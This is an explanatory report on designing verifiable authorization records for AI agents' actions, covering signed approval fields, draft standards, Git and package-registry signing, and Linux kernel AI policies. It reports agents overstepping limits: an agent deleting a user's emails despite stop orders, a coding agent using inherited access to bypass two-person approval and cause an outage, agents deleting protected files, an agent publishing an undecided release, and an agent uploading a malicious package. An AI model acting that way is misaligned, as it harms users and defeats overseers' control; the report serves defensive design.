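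People are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about the small annoyance of a needless question, so the gap between 276 and 81 doesn't by itself show that agents should ask more. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated asking too often among the least serious failures, at 1.93 on a scale of one to five. That supports erring towards asking, at least while questions are few.

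These counts can't be read as rates, because they count posts rather than tasks, people choose what to post, and the communities lean heavily towards programmers. The categories' ranking on Reddit had almost no relation to how many of the 73 users surveyed had experienced each one (rank correlation 0.03). The automatic sorting also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

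The survey gives another reason to expect complaints to understate overreach. Users thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice, and they counted acting without asking and sub-agents with too much power among these. A user whose agent posts a file to a forum without telling them can't complain about it until they find out.

Public incident databases have a similar bias towards harm that somebody noticed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents from two such databases into 12 overlapping types of failure. The largest type, with 261 incidents, was "boundary violation", in which the system did more than the user had asked or reached further than the user knew it could. In 170 of these, the system had little autonomy, and some were very different from an unauthorized filing. In one of those 170, an image tool lightened an Asian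 student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot.

A smaller type, with 44 incidents, is more relevant to authorization records. In these incidents, an agent takes authority given for one purpose and uses it for another. For example, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. This let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The engineer's access was valid, but the agent used it in place of approvals that nobody had given. Requiring two signed approvals for that particular change would have stopped it, because inheriting an engineer's login should not give an agent a second person's approval.

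### Why limits written as instructions fail

When Mittal and colleagues asked users how they would prevent a repeat, the most common answer was to change the instructions. This takes little effort and sometimes works, but the instruction has to stay in the model's context for the whole task, which doesn't always happen.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, lost much of her email when an AI agent exceeded her instructions (Goldman, 2026, *Fortune*). She was using OpenClaw, agent software that ran on a small computer in her home. After testing it for weeks on a practice inbox, she used it on her real one. Her instruction, which the developer Simon Willison reproduces, asked for suggestions on what to archive or delete and ended "don't action until I tell you to".

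The agent started deleting emails. Yue sent "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and two more orders to stop in the next two minutes, but it kept going until she had to run to the computer to end it. Goldman says the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Wang and colleagues say it deleted more than 200 emails.

Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and according to Yue, the summary left out her instruction to wait. Her weeks of successful testing had not covered this case because the practice inbox was too small.

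Standing instructions may have been a second cause. OpenClaw also read these from files, and some had told it to be proactive. Yue had deleted the ones she could find, but she said she might have missed one (quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). If she did, the agent had two conflicting instructions from the same person. Zhang and colleagues list this kind of conflict, between a standing setting and a current request, among the pressures behind real cases of overreach. They also list old instructions that still seem to apply after circumstances have changed, and goals that can't all be met and that the user hasn't ranked.

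An agent can exceed a limit even when the limit is clearly stated and nothing opposes it. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, the prompt specified what was out of scope and the folder contained a file marked "do not delete". OpenHands with GLM-4.6 deleted that file and the rest of its folder as leftover clutter. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a prohibition in a prompt reaches the model through the same channel as the task, so the model weighs it against everything else it has read.

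Yue wanted only suggestions, so giving the agent access to read but not delete would have been enough, without a limit in the prompt or a signed record. A record becomes useful when the agent needs the power to delete or publish, but only for specific items that a human has approved.

Moving the limit into software does not make a vague request precise, though. In one AuthorizationBench task, a performer asked an AI agent to send the dates of some shows to a booking agent. The AI agent sent the dates, but also the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer called this overreach because the performer had authorized only dates. The AI model used to judge the runs classified the extra details as harmless context. Software could easily have enforced "send the date column and nothing else", but somebody would first have had to decide that this was what the performer meant.

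## What must the record contain?

Anyone who checks an authorization record has to decide whether a particular request matches what a human allowed. Starting with a record that contains almost no detail helps show how much that decision requires.

Suppose Ruth's co-author has finished checking the dataset, and Ruth wants her agent to post the preprint that cites it. She types "Approved" into a text file and has the agent send the file to the preprint server with the manuscript.

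### From "Approved" to a usable record

The agent could have written that file itself, so the record needs a signature from a private key that the agent can't use. Ruth's code-signing key would be a poor choice because it is on the same laptop as the agent. Even a signature from a well-guarded key leaves some doubt about whether Ruth herself approved, and other evidence is needed to settle that.

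The agent could still attach a signed "Approved" to any request, including an order to delete the code repository. The record therefore has to specify the permitted *action* as finely as the receiving service does. At Ruth's data repository, uploading a draft and publishing it are separate operations, so permission to "deposit the dataset" would not have solved her original problem.

The agent could also get approval for one manuscript and send another. Including the file's *digest* in the record prevents that, but the PDF's digest doesn't cover the title, list of authors and licence that the agent types into the server's form. The record should include a second digest for these entries. This works only if everyone writes the entries in the same order and format, since one extra space would change the result. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández require such a "canonical" encoding, and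 warn that without it people could disagree about which request was authorized.

Standing grants need another arrangement, and so do Git commits, because a commit has no identifier until somebody makes it.

An agent could take the right action on the right file and still publish it in the wrong place. Anthropic's model did something similar when it moved from a practice form to the State Department's live site. Ruth's record has to identify one *destination* and distinguish the server's live site from any test version.

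The record also identifies the *agent* that may use it, so that a copy is useless to anybody else's software. The preprint server will keep a copy, and Ruth may send one to her co-author. A public key identifies the agent better than the name of an AI model, because many people's agents run on the same model. Ruth's agent signs its request with the matching private key, which no other agent has.

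The signature on the record shows which key signed it, but the server must also check whose key it is and whether that person was allowed to give this permission. A student on the project may have a valid key but no right to publish the paper. The record therefore names the *approver*, and the server looks that person up in a list.

Whether Ruth's approval is enough depends on her lab's rules, which might let the first author approve a preprint alone this year and require every author's approval next year. If the record doesn't identify the *policy* under which she approved the preprint, someone checking it later may apply the wrong one. A digest of the policy's text identifies it more reliably than its title, because people often change a policy without renaming it.

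Ruth might also approve the preprint and then forget about it. Without a *validity window*, the agent could post it six months later. The right length depends on the task. In the prototype that *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* describes, permission lasted a median of five minutes for a destructive action and two for an emergency action. An afternoon seems reasonable for a preprint.

Within that afternoon, the agent could send the same request ten times and create ten preprints, each with its own permanent DOI. The record therefore needs a *number of uses* and a nonce, a long random number that lets the server recognize a record it has already accepted.

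Sometimes the file stays the same but the facts around it change. Ruth wants the preprint to appear only while the dataset it cites is public. She can add this as a *condition*, which the server checks just before publishing. Similarly, in an example from *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, permission to shut down a server includes an obligation to confirm that the server no longer receives traffic. Software must be able to look up whether a condition is met, so "My co-author is still happy with it" would need a second signature instead.

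Finally, Ruth may change her mind. The record should specify a *means of revocation*, such as a list where the server can check whether she has withdrawn her approval. Otherwise she can only wait for the approval to expire. The revocation has to reach the server before the preprint appears, because the DOI will remain even if she revokes her approval later.

### The record in use

Ruth's finished record might look like this. All the values are invented, and the digests are shortened.

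| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Approver | Ruth, key R-1 |
| Agent | Ruth's writing agent, key A-7 |
| Action | Publish a new preprint |
| Artifact | manuscript.pdf, digest 3be8…; form entries, digest 70fa… |
| Destination | The preprint server's live site |
| Validity window | December 1, 2026, 14:00 to 18:00 UTC |
| Number of uses | One, with nonce 8f2c… |
| Condition | The dataset's DOI leads to a public dataset |
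| Policy | The lab's publication rules, version 3, digest d415… |
| Revocation | Entry 8f2c… in the lab's revocation list |
| Signature | Made with key R-1, over every field above |

Let *r* be the record, *q* the agent's request and *t* the time when the request arrives. The server's test is

Accept(*r*, *q*, *t*) = Signed ∧ Match ∧ Scope ∧ Time ∧ Unused ∧ Unrevoked ∧ Conditions ∧ Entitled

The symbol ∧ means "and", so one failure is enough for a refusal.

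| Term | What has to be true | What the server needs besides the record |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Ruth's key produced the signature | Ruth's public key |
| Match | The digests of the file and form entries equal those in the record | The file and the entries |
| Scope | The agent, action and destination are the ones in the record | The agent's signed request |
| Time | *t* falls inside the window | A correct clock |
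| Unused | The server has not accepted this nonce before | Its list of accepted nonces |
| Unrevoked | Ruth has not withdrawn her approval | The current revocation list |
| Conditions | The dataset is public | A DOI lookup |
| Entitled | The policy lets Ruth approve this action | The policy and the list of approvers |

At 14:05 the agent notices that a reference in the manuscript has the wrong year. It corrects the year, exports the PDF again and sends it. The new digest begins with a94d instead of 3be8, so Match is false and the server rejects the PDF. The digest changes whether an edit corrects a reference or alters a result, so Ruth would have to look at the new version and sign again.

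This strictness can be inconvenient because many programs write the export time into a PDF, and exporting an unchanged manuscript twice can then produce two different digests. Ruth should therefore sign for the exported file and have the agent send that same file. If the server then stamps a date on the published copy, it must also keep the original so that others can repeat the check.

Ruth decides to correct the wrong year in the next version. At 14:20 the agent sends the original file. Every term is true, so the server publishes the preprint and adds the nonce to its list. The server has to check and update the list in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of the request arrived together, it could find the nonce unused both times.

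The connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent, which tries again at 14:21. Nothing about the file or the approval has changed, but Unused is now false, so the server refuses to create a second preprint. Ideally it also returns a link to the existing one, so that the agent doesn't conclude that the deposit failed and look for a way around the refusal.

### What existing formats leave undefined

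PROV, which the web standards body W3C recommended in 2013, is a vocabulary for describing how something came about. It uses "agent" for anything that bears some responsibility, so both Ruth and her software would count as agents. Two statements from its data model, W3C's *PROV DM*, come close to describing the deposit:

actedOnBehalfOf(*writing agent*, *Ruth*, *deposit*)

wasAssociatedWith(*deposit*, *writing agent*, *plan*)

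Together they mean that the software made the deposit for Ruth and relied on a plan, which is a set of steps that one or more agents intend to take towards a goal. Ruth could store her authorization there, but PROV defines no attributes for plans, so another lab might store something different. A plan also does not need the principal's approval. When Ruth's agent published the unchecked dataset, "publish the dataset" may well have been part of its plan.

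The statement about acting on Ruth's behalf is vague as well. W3C defines delegation as an assignment of authority and responsibility, but leaves open who bears the responsibility and how much. Its example is a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. The statement doesn't have to name an activity, so it could cover one deposit or everything the software does. PROV can also record who made a set of statements, but that record is itself only a statement, so a verifier would need a signature from outside the vocabulary to trust it.

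ADAPT Centre's *The GDPR Provenance ontology* (2017) extends PROV with terms for recording consent and documenting compliance with European data protection law. It can describe both what should happen and what did happen. An authorization record also needs to describe both, because the verifier compares an allowed act with a requested one. Ruth's lab would still need its own terms, because consent to the use of personal data differs from consent to publish a paper.

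The in-toto attestation is a better container because it is signed. DevGuard, a guide to software security, compares it to a letter in an envelope. According to JFrog's *Evidence Envelope*, the envelope contains the encoded content, a label for the content type, and one or more signatures. The letter contains the subject's digest, a predicate (the claim itself), and a predicate type, which software uses to interpret the claim. Ruth's two digests would be the subjects, and most of the other fields would go in the predicate.

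SLSA (2025) shows how this could work for a release on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. In the example, npm attests that it received a file with a certain digest for a certain project, and the predicate contains a release number. The predicate has no field for a person who approved the release, but a new predicate type could add one. Patchwork, a small tool for logging AI coding sessions, defines its own type, which links a description of the session to the digest of a commit.

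A new type would have to specify several things that in-toto leaves to its users: whether "approved" means that a person agreed or that software applied a rule, whether the approval expires, and how often the agent can use it. Without agreement on these, two services could accept the same valid signature as permission for different things. GitHub's command for checking attestations, *gh attestation verify*, can require an exact identity in the signer's certificate, but somebody would still have to write the checks for a nonce or a revocation list.

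An in-toto statement can list several digests of the same file, computed with different hash algorithms, and a match on any one is enough. If a verifier accepts an outdated algorithm for which people can construct a different file with the same digest, the modern digest listed beside it offers no protection. The verifier therefore has to decide beforehand which algorithms it will accept.

### A draft standard for approving one action

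*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) sets out the EMILIA Protocol (EP), a format much closer to Ruth's record. Its main example, an agent seeking to release a $2.4 million bank transfer, goes roughly as follows.

1. The agent's proposal lists the action, the target system, the amount, the recipient and the policy. Software puts the proposal in canonical form and computes its digest, the "action hash".
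2. A coordinating service prepares a document for each approver to sign. It contains the action hash, the policy's digest, the agent's identity, the destination, a nonce and an expiry time, which in the example is 15 minutes later.
3. The approver's device displays the action. After a fingerprint or PIN check, it signs the document with a key that the coordinating service doesn't hold. If the approver refuses, the device signs the refusal.
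4. The system that will release the money checks the signatures and the other terms. It also compares the policy's digest with the policy now in force.
5. That system marks the authorization as consumed and makes the transfer. The coordinating service then issues a receipt and adds it to a log.

The party that proposes an action may not approve it. If the policy requires two approvers, they must be different people, and both must approve the same attempt. Otherwise, if two attempts at the same transfer overlap and each gets one signature, somebody could combine the signatures into what looks like a joint approval. To prevent this, the receiving side issues a random value for each attempt, and every approver's document must include it.

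According to an earlier version of the draft, this separation doesn't stop two approvers from colluding, one person from enrolling under two names, or someone from forcing an approver to sign. It would also do little to protect Ruth if her agent could use her key.

Schrock allows three answers at the fourth step: satisfied, refused and indeterminate. The answer is indeterminate when, for example, the revocation list is offline. This usefully adds to Ruth's test, in which every term was either true or false. A preprint server could hold an indeterminate request and try again later, because a short delay does less harm than a mistaken DOI.

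An auditor can check the receipt offline. The log combines the digests of its receipts, pair by pair, until one digest remains, and signs that digest. Each receipt includes the intermediate digests needed to repeat the calculation. The auditor can confirm that the receipt was in the log and that the approvers' keys signed this exact action within the window.

Offline checking can't show whether an approver's key has since been revoked, or whether another system has accepted the same authorization. In July, Schrock wrote that a receipt could prove offline that a human had approved an action "exactly once". The August version rightly drops this claim, because single use depends on what every other system has done, and no file can contain that. Ruth's record mostly avoids this problem by naming one destination, so only that server's list of nonces matters.

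The strength of the protection depends on who runs the check. According to Schrock, it is strongest when the system that performs the action refuses to act without valid approval. Software between the agent and that system can stop an agent's mistakes, but whoever controls the software can bypass it. In the weakest arrangement, the action goes ahead with or without valid approval, and the receipt only helps an auditor afterwards.

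The draft has little official standing so far. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF's page for the August 9 version lists no responsible area director and no publication stream, so Schrock is proposing a standard that the IETF has not adopted. The next version followed a week later and expires on February 17, 2027. The draft also has competitors. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) describes a growing family of drafts for signed receipts about agents' actions. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) proposes a way for a service to demand approval of one particular operation through OAuth, a widely used system for granting programs access to accounts.

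Schrock tested the design with formal models, which are mathematical descriptions of a system that software can check against stated rules. In these models, nobody can reuse an approval, approve their own action or act on an incomplete set of signatures. One model satisfied ten such rules. When Schrock removed two safeguards, the software found the attacks they were meant to prevent. For example, without the list of consumed authorizations, the same receipt worked twice.

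These results concern the design, not any particular installation. The ten-rule model assumes signatures are unbreakable, and it doesn't cover faulty clocks, collusion, badly written policies or errors in the code that reads a request. None of the models shows how an AI agent will behave. Testing of the code is also at an early stage. A separately written verifier passed 164 test cases in July, but the pre-execution check in the fourth step came later and has 27 cases, all from the project's own repository.

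### Keeping approvals private

Ruth's record reveals her name, when she was working, which agent she uses and what rules her lab follows. One such record is fairly harmless, but a public archive of them could show who works with whom and which employees can approve a large payment, which would help someone plan a fraud.

The server could easily avoid some of this by publishing only a digest of each record and giving the record itself to people with a reason to see it. Schrock also lets a record contain digests in place of sensitive values such as account numbers. A plain digest doesn't hide a short number, because an outsider can compute the digest of every possible number until one matches. Adding a secret random value to the number before computing the digest, known as salting, prevents this. Free text is harder to protect. In EP, an agent can add a short explanation of why it wants approval,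 and the July version warns that this text may leak private details or fragments of the agent's instructions.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose hiding much more, with a zero-knowledge proof. This is a method for convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The agent gives the server six public values: its own identifier, a digest of the request, a digest of the circumstances, the policy's identifier, a nonce and a time. It keeps the request itself, the circumstances, its private key and its "attributes" secret. The attributes are whatever facts about the agent the policy depends on. The proof then has to establish

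BindPrincipal ∧ BindRequest ∧ BindContext ∧ SatisfyPolicy

The first three terms mean that the agent knows the secret behind its identifier and that the secret request and circumstances produce the public digests. They prevent anyone from moving a valid proof to another agent, request or situation. SatisfyPolicy means the secret values meet the policy's rule. The server checks the nonce and the time separately, because a proof can't contain a list of what the server has already accepted.

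The researchers' prototype does part of this. It links a proof to an agent and to the digest of its plan, keeps the attributes secret and rejects a repeated nonce. It leaves out the circumstances and has one fixed policy, which the public values don't identify. On a desktop computer, producing an 805-byte proof took about 0.35 seconds and checking it about 0.31, including program startup. That is fast enough for publishing a preprint. However, nobody has independently audited the prototype, and changing the kind of rule it applies means rebuilding the proof system.

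The four terms don't include a human approver, which is the larger gap. They also don't require anyone to vouch for the agent's attributes, so an agent that knew the rule could choose attributes that satisfy it. These problems could both be remedied by making Ruth's signature on the request one of the secret values and proving that the signature is valid and that her key is on the lab's list of approvers. The researchers did not build this version, which would need a more complex proof.

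For a preprint, the request would soon be public anyway, so the main thing left to hide would be who approved it. The journal editor would learn that somebody on the lab's list had approved the publication, but not that it was Ruth. If the preprint later turned out to be a mistake, the editor would have to get the name from the lab, which could provide it only if it had kept its own record.

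## How do code repositories and package registries record approval?

Ruth's analysis code is also a small Python package that other labs install from PyPI. A user reports that one function rounds a result wrongly, and Ruth asks her agent to fix it. The fix has to go through a commit, a review, a merge, a build and an upload before anyone can install it. Each step leaves a record, often a signed one, but most of these records are about where the code came from and only a few about what a person agreed to.

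### Author, committer and signer

A Git commit records the names of the author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who added it to the project's history. They are different people when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch (a proposed change in text form) that somebody else emailed. Both names are easy to fake, so a careful reader looks at the signature instead.

The signer of a commit may be neither its author nor the person who wanted the change. If Ruth merges the fix on GitHub's website and chooses to "squash" its commits into one, GitHub creates a new commit and signs it with GitHub's own key. The main branch shows a "Verified" commit that neither Ruth nor her agent signed. The signature is evidence that an account with permission to merge requested the merge, but an agent with Ruth's token could have made that request.

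Some projects accept only signed commits. For a while this rule accidentally kept Copilot out, because it couldn't sign its commits and GitHub disabled it wherever the rule applied. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) announced that administrators could exempt Copilot from chosen rules while keeping them for people. Copilot has signed its commits since April 2026, and GitHub notes that it can now work in these repositories without an exemption. The software company Tenki warns that if a project requires signatures but not reviews, an agent's verified commits can reach the main branch unreviewed. A maintainer who saw the signature rule as a form of human control would have to add a separate rule requiring approval.

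### Only humans may sign off

The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, has long asked contributors to end the description of each patch with a line such as "Signed-off-by: Ruth" and an email address. According to *Sign your work*, a copy of the kernel's instructions, this line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). By adding it, contributors personally state that they wrote the patch or otherwise have the right to pass it on as open source.

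The Signed-off-by line is plain text, not a cryptographic signature. Git adds it automatically if the user sets one option, so an agent could easily add it too. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits this, stating that AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags" because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check its licensing, add the sign-off personally and take full responsibility.

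The same page sets out a procedure for agents that find and fix bugs. The agent may write the fix, test it, commit it and work out which maintainers should receive it. It must then leave sending the patch to a human, because "the assistant must never send anything itself". This comes closer to a rule about authorization than the sign-off does, since it requires a person to act before the patch reaches anyone else. But the kernel's mailing lists receive only an email from Ruth's address, which doesn't show whether Ruth or her agent sent it.

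A sign-off also covers less than an authorization record. It concerns the right to contribute the code and specifies no destination, expiry date or limit on use. It may not apply to the exact text that ends up in the kernel, because each maintainer who passes the patch along adds another sign-off, and some edit the patch. Ruth's sign-off stays in place although she may not have seen the last edit.

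### The tag that most patches lacked

Until recently, the kernel project also asked contributors to declare help from AI. The policy grew out of a maintainers' meeting in late 2025. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, promised to document the policy but did not commit to enforcing it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the version in Linux 7.0 called for an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and its model version.

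In July 2026, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026) shortened this line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). Brauner argued that naming models gave companies free advertising and maintainers little information. In October, Levin proposed dropping the line. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) described the proposal as a decision that key maintainers had already made. By early November, the kernel's documentation no longer required the line but still allowed only humans to sign off.

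The main argument against the tag was that nobody could check it. In a message quoted by Stoakes (2026) on the kernel's mailing list, Vlastimil Babka pointed out that a contributor can deny using AI, and there is no definite proof even when a patch has every sign of it. If maintainers give tagged patches a lower priority, the rule also penalizes honest contributors, who then have a reason to stop disclosing. Babka wanted maintainers to be free to set aside work that looks like careless AI output, with or without a tag. Stoakes agreed, having done this before and found the second-guessing that followed exhausting.

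Layton (2026), in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, asked what the attribution was for. It could be a reason to review a patch more closely or to ignore it, or material for later statistics, and each use would call for different details. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that the tag was already useful for reviewing patches. If contributors left it out, he could ask them about it, and if they then lied, "that's on them". Laurent Pinchart suggested a more informative line stating what the AI had done, such as generating test cases (quoted by Stoakes).

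By October Kroah-Hartman also supported removal. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) gives the figures behind Levin's proposal. About 10% of the 18,533 commits to the version then in preparation had the tag, though developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors hadn't heard of the rule and others ignored it on purpose. When forwarding Brauner's change, the editor of the kernel's documentation pointed out that at least one maintainer had been removing the tags before applying patches. Pinchart still argued that clear expectations matter even if some people break them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered that developers should understand their code and that the kernel would not make "stupid rules" about tools.

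Nobody has measured how many of the untagged commits involved AI. But if the developers' impression was even roughly right, a missing tag was almost no evidence that a commit was made without AI, and the critics had the stronger argument.

Disclosure now belongs mostly in other places. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to describe their tools, and to include the prompts if a few of them produced most of the code. According to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), the maintainers agreed that details about AI could go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Cover letters don't normally become part of a commit, and LPAR, a personal blog, objects that people who later find a serious defect won't readily know whether AI-generated code caused it. That loss matters for research on AI code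 but much less for questions of authority, because "Assisted-by" told readers about a tool and never recorded that a person had allowed the submission.

QEMU, a program that imitates one computer on another, applied the same DCO more strictly. Under its policy patch, *docs: define policy forbidding use of AI code generators*, maintainers were to decline any contribution they believed to include or derive from AI-generated content. The concern was that a contributor may not be able to certify the right to submit code when nobody is sure about the copyright in a model's output. Hrdina proposed the same ban for libvirt, a related project, in *docs: hacking: Define policy forbidding use of AI code generators*.

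In May 2026, Bonzini (2026) proposed relaxing QEMU's ban on AI code, arguing that it had been easy to maintain while such code was rarely usable but that better tools had made it harder to justify. Maintainers can't reliably recognize AI code, so the ban depended on contributors' honesty as much as the kernel's disclosure tag did. Neither a ban nor a disclosure rule would solve Ruth's problem, since an agent can submit code without permission even if a human wrote all of it.

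### Who may approve an agent's pull request

On GitHub, contributors usually propose changes through a pull request, a page where others can read and approve the changes before someone merges them. A project can require a certain number of approvals.

If Ruth gives the task to Copilot, the agent opens the pull request as a draft. GitHub does not count Ruth's approval towards the required number, so someone else has to approve. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that this rule is meant to keep the review independent. Ruth chose the task and may have corrected the agent as it worked, so she is closer to an author than a reviewer.

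The agent on Ruth's laptop, by contrast, uses her account, so GitHub treats its pull request as hers and won't let her approve it. This happens to be the right result. But if she gave the agent its own account, GitHub would treat them as two contributors. Ruth could then approve the work she had ordered, and the project's page would show an author and an independent reviewer. GitHub can apply its stricter rule to Copilot because it can identify who started each Copilot task, which it can't do for an agent that somebody runs at home.

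Copilot's pull requests have a second safeguard. GitHub Actions is a service that runs a project's scripts, or "workflows", whenever something changes. Workflows can run tests, but they can also hold the passwords needed to publish a release. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so workflows on its changes wait until a human clicks a button. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this approval step to get test results sooner, which is reasonable if the workflows only run tests but risky if they can publish.

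A GitHub project can now count Copilot's approval towards the number of approvals a pull request needs (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default, and GitHub cancels Copilot's approval if somebody adds new commits. Once a project turns the feature on, meeting a one-approval requirement no longer implies that any human agreed to the change.

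### An approval that anyone can check

GitHub stores these approvals on its own servers. Someone who downloads a full copy of Ruth's repository gets every commit but no proof that her co-author approved the fix. The copy also wouldn't show whether an administrator had turned off the review requirement for an hour.

gittuf, a security tool for Git, stores approvals in the repository as signed attestations. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) compares the two methods: GitHub's required reviewers are a setting that GitHub's software checks, while gittuf's signatures can be "answerable from the repository alone". A project writes a policy listing whose keys may approve which changes. It might require two signatures from a named group for the main branch, or only for one sensitive folder.

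An approver can't sign a commit that doesn't exist yet. The commit's digest depends on its message, date and committer, and these are settled only when somebody merges. gittuf avoids the problem by having the approver sign the intended result. The functions in gittuf's code for checking such an approval, which it calls a reference authorization, take three values:

(*b*, *c*, *T*)

Here *b* is the name of the branch, *c* is the commit the branch points to before the change, and *T* is the digest of the file tree (the complete set of files and folders in one version of the project) after the change. The digest depends only on those files and folders, so the approver's computer can compute it before the change is made.

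Suppose the main branch is at commit 5c1e… and the agent's fix would produce the tree 9b07…. Ruth's co-author reads the change and signs

(main, 5c1e…, 9b07…)

Somebody then merges the fix, which creates a new commit *c′*. A verifier accepts the change if the branch was at 5c1e… immediately before and

Tree(*c′*) = 9b07… ∧ |*S*| ≥ *m*

where *S* is the set of entitled people whose signatures support the change, and *m* is the number the policy requires. If the agent alters one more line before merging, the tree's digest changes and the approval no longer fits. The verifier doesn't need to know who wrote the fix or who carried out the merge, because any merge that passes leaves the same files in place.

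An approval is also tied to the starting commit. If a student merges something else first, the main branch moves to 81fa…, but the co-author's approval still names 5c1e…, so gittuf rejects it. This protects the co-author, since two changes can each be correct and still break something together. gittuf's *Releases* mentions a change made for this purpose, which bases authorizations on the tree that the merge would produce. In a busy project, though, approvers might have to sign the same fix several times as other work arrives.

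The starting commit also limits reuse of the approval. Once the branch has moved on from 5c1e…, nobody can use the approval without first moving the branch back. Ruth's record for the preprint needed a nonce to limit reuse. However, a reference authorization has no expiry date, so the co-author's approval would stay usable for months in a project where nothing else changed.

According to its design document, gittuf is designed so that any developer who can download the repository can check it. A verifier goes through gittuf's log of changes to each branch and tests whether each change satisfied the policy. This protects against a dishonest administrator or a break-in at GitHub, but not against an agent that can use an approver's key.

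Signing by hand is a burden for people who are used to clicking a button, so gittuf offers a GitHub app that records each pull request approval as an attestation. The approver needs no key, but the guarantee is weaker because the attestation relies on GitHub's report of the click. If Ruth's co-author has an agent that can use the co-author's GitHub account, the app will record the agent's click as a human approval.

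Version 1.2 of SLSA, the security framework whose attestations were discussed earlier, added a "source track" with four levels in November 2025. The first level requires version control, the second a preserved history with provenance, and the third technical controls that apply continuously. At the fourth, two trusted people must agree to each change before it enters a protected branch, and the person who uploads the change can be one of them.

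SLSA counts only humans here, so if an agent has its own account, two humans would have to agree to its fix. If the agent works through Ruth's account, the system treats Ruth as the uploader and requires only her co-author's agreement. The fix would then meet the highest level although only one person had looked at it. Organizations can exempt trusted automation from review, which makes sense for a program that copies files between repositories in a fixed way. The exemption would be a poor fit for a coding agent, whose behaviour can change with the text it reads.

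### From merged code to a package

Once the fix is in the main branch, Ruth still has to build the package and upload it to PyPI. She used to do this from her laptop with a long-lived token. Anyone who stole such a token could publish whatever they liked, so PyPI introduced "trusted publishing" in 2023, and npm followed in 2025. Ruth tells PyPI once which repository and which workflow may publish her package. A release then works like this:

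1. Somebody adds a tag, such as "v1.4.1", to a commit. The tag starts the release workflow on a fresh machine at GitHub.
2. GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived identity token. GitHub signs it, and it states the repository, the workflow, the commit and the account that started the run.
3. The workflow builds the package and shows the identity token to PyPI. If the details match what Ruth registered, PyPI returns an upload token that works for 15 minutes and only for her project.
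4. The workflow also shows an identity token to Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links a new key to this workflow. The workflow signs an attestation with the package's digest and then discards the key.
5. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log, and PyPI publishes the package with its attestation.

With this setup, there is no long-lived password to steal, and Ruth has no signing key to lose. A user in another lab can confirm that this workflow produced the downloaded file and can look up the commit the workflow started from.

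Sigstore covers only the path from a commit to a package in a registry. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* points out that this assumes the maintainers approved the commit. Even if gittuf shows that they did, approving a change to the code is different from deciding to release it. Ruth might want the rounding fix in the main branch today but released next month, after she has warned users that some published results will change.

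### A release that nobody decided on

Suppose Ruth tells her agent to fix a rounding error and "get it ready for release". The agent fixes it, and her co-author approves the change. The agent merges it, raises the version number and writes the release notes. It also adds the tag v1.4.1, perhaps because the last five releases had one, and four minutes later the new version is on PyPI.

| Check | Result |
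|---|---|
| Did an entitled person approve the code? | Yes, Ruth's co-author |
| Did the release come from the registered repository and workflow? | Yes |
| Is Sigstore's certificate genuine? | Yes, it names that workflow |
| Does the package match the digest in the attestation? | Yes |
| Which account started the release? | Ruth's |
| Did a person decide to release version 1.4.1? | No record either way |

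These records are accurate. Ruth's account started the release, and the package came from reviewed code. But the provenance would be identical if Ruth had deliberately added the tag herself, so stricter checks of it wouldn't help. A user could verify every signature and still install a version that Ruth had meant to hold back.

The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded from its own PyPI account was a simpler case, because nobody could have confused it with an established project's release. An agent working inside an established project, by contrast, uses that project's registered workflow and benefits from its reputation.

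Human attackers have exploited the same gap. In December 2024 they tampered with the release process of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for analysing images, by planting malicious files in a cache that the project's workflow reused between runs. The workflow then built two releases containing cryptocurrency-mining software and published them through trusted publishing with valid attestations. The malicious code never appeared in the project's repository. The attestations didn't stop the releases, because the project's own workflow had produced them, but they did help investigators trace the packages to that workflow.

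### Making the release wait for a person

Ruth could add a human decision at GitHub, just before the upload, or at PyPI, just after it.

On GitHub, Ruth creates an "environment" called "release" and lists up to six people or teams as required reviewers. The workflow then stops at the publishing step until one of them approves. This is already available and free for public repositories, but whether it would stop her agent depends on several settings.

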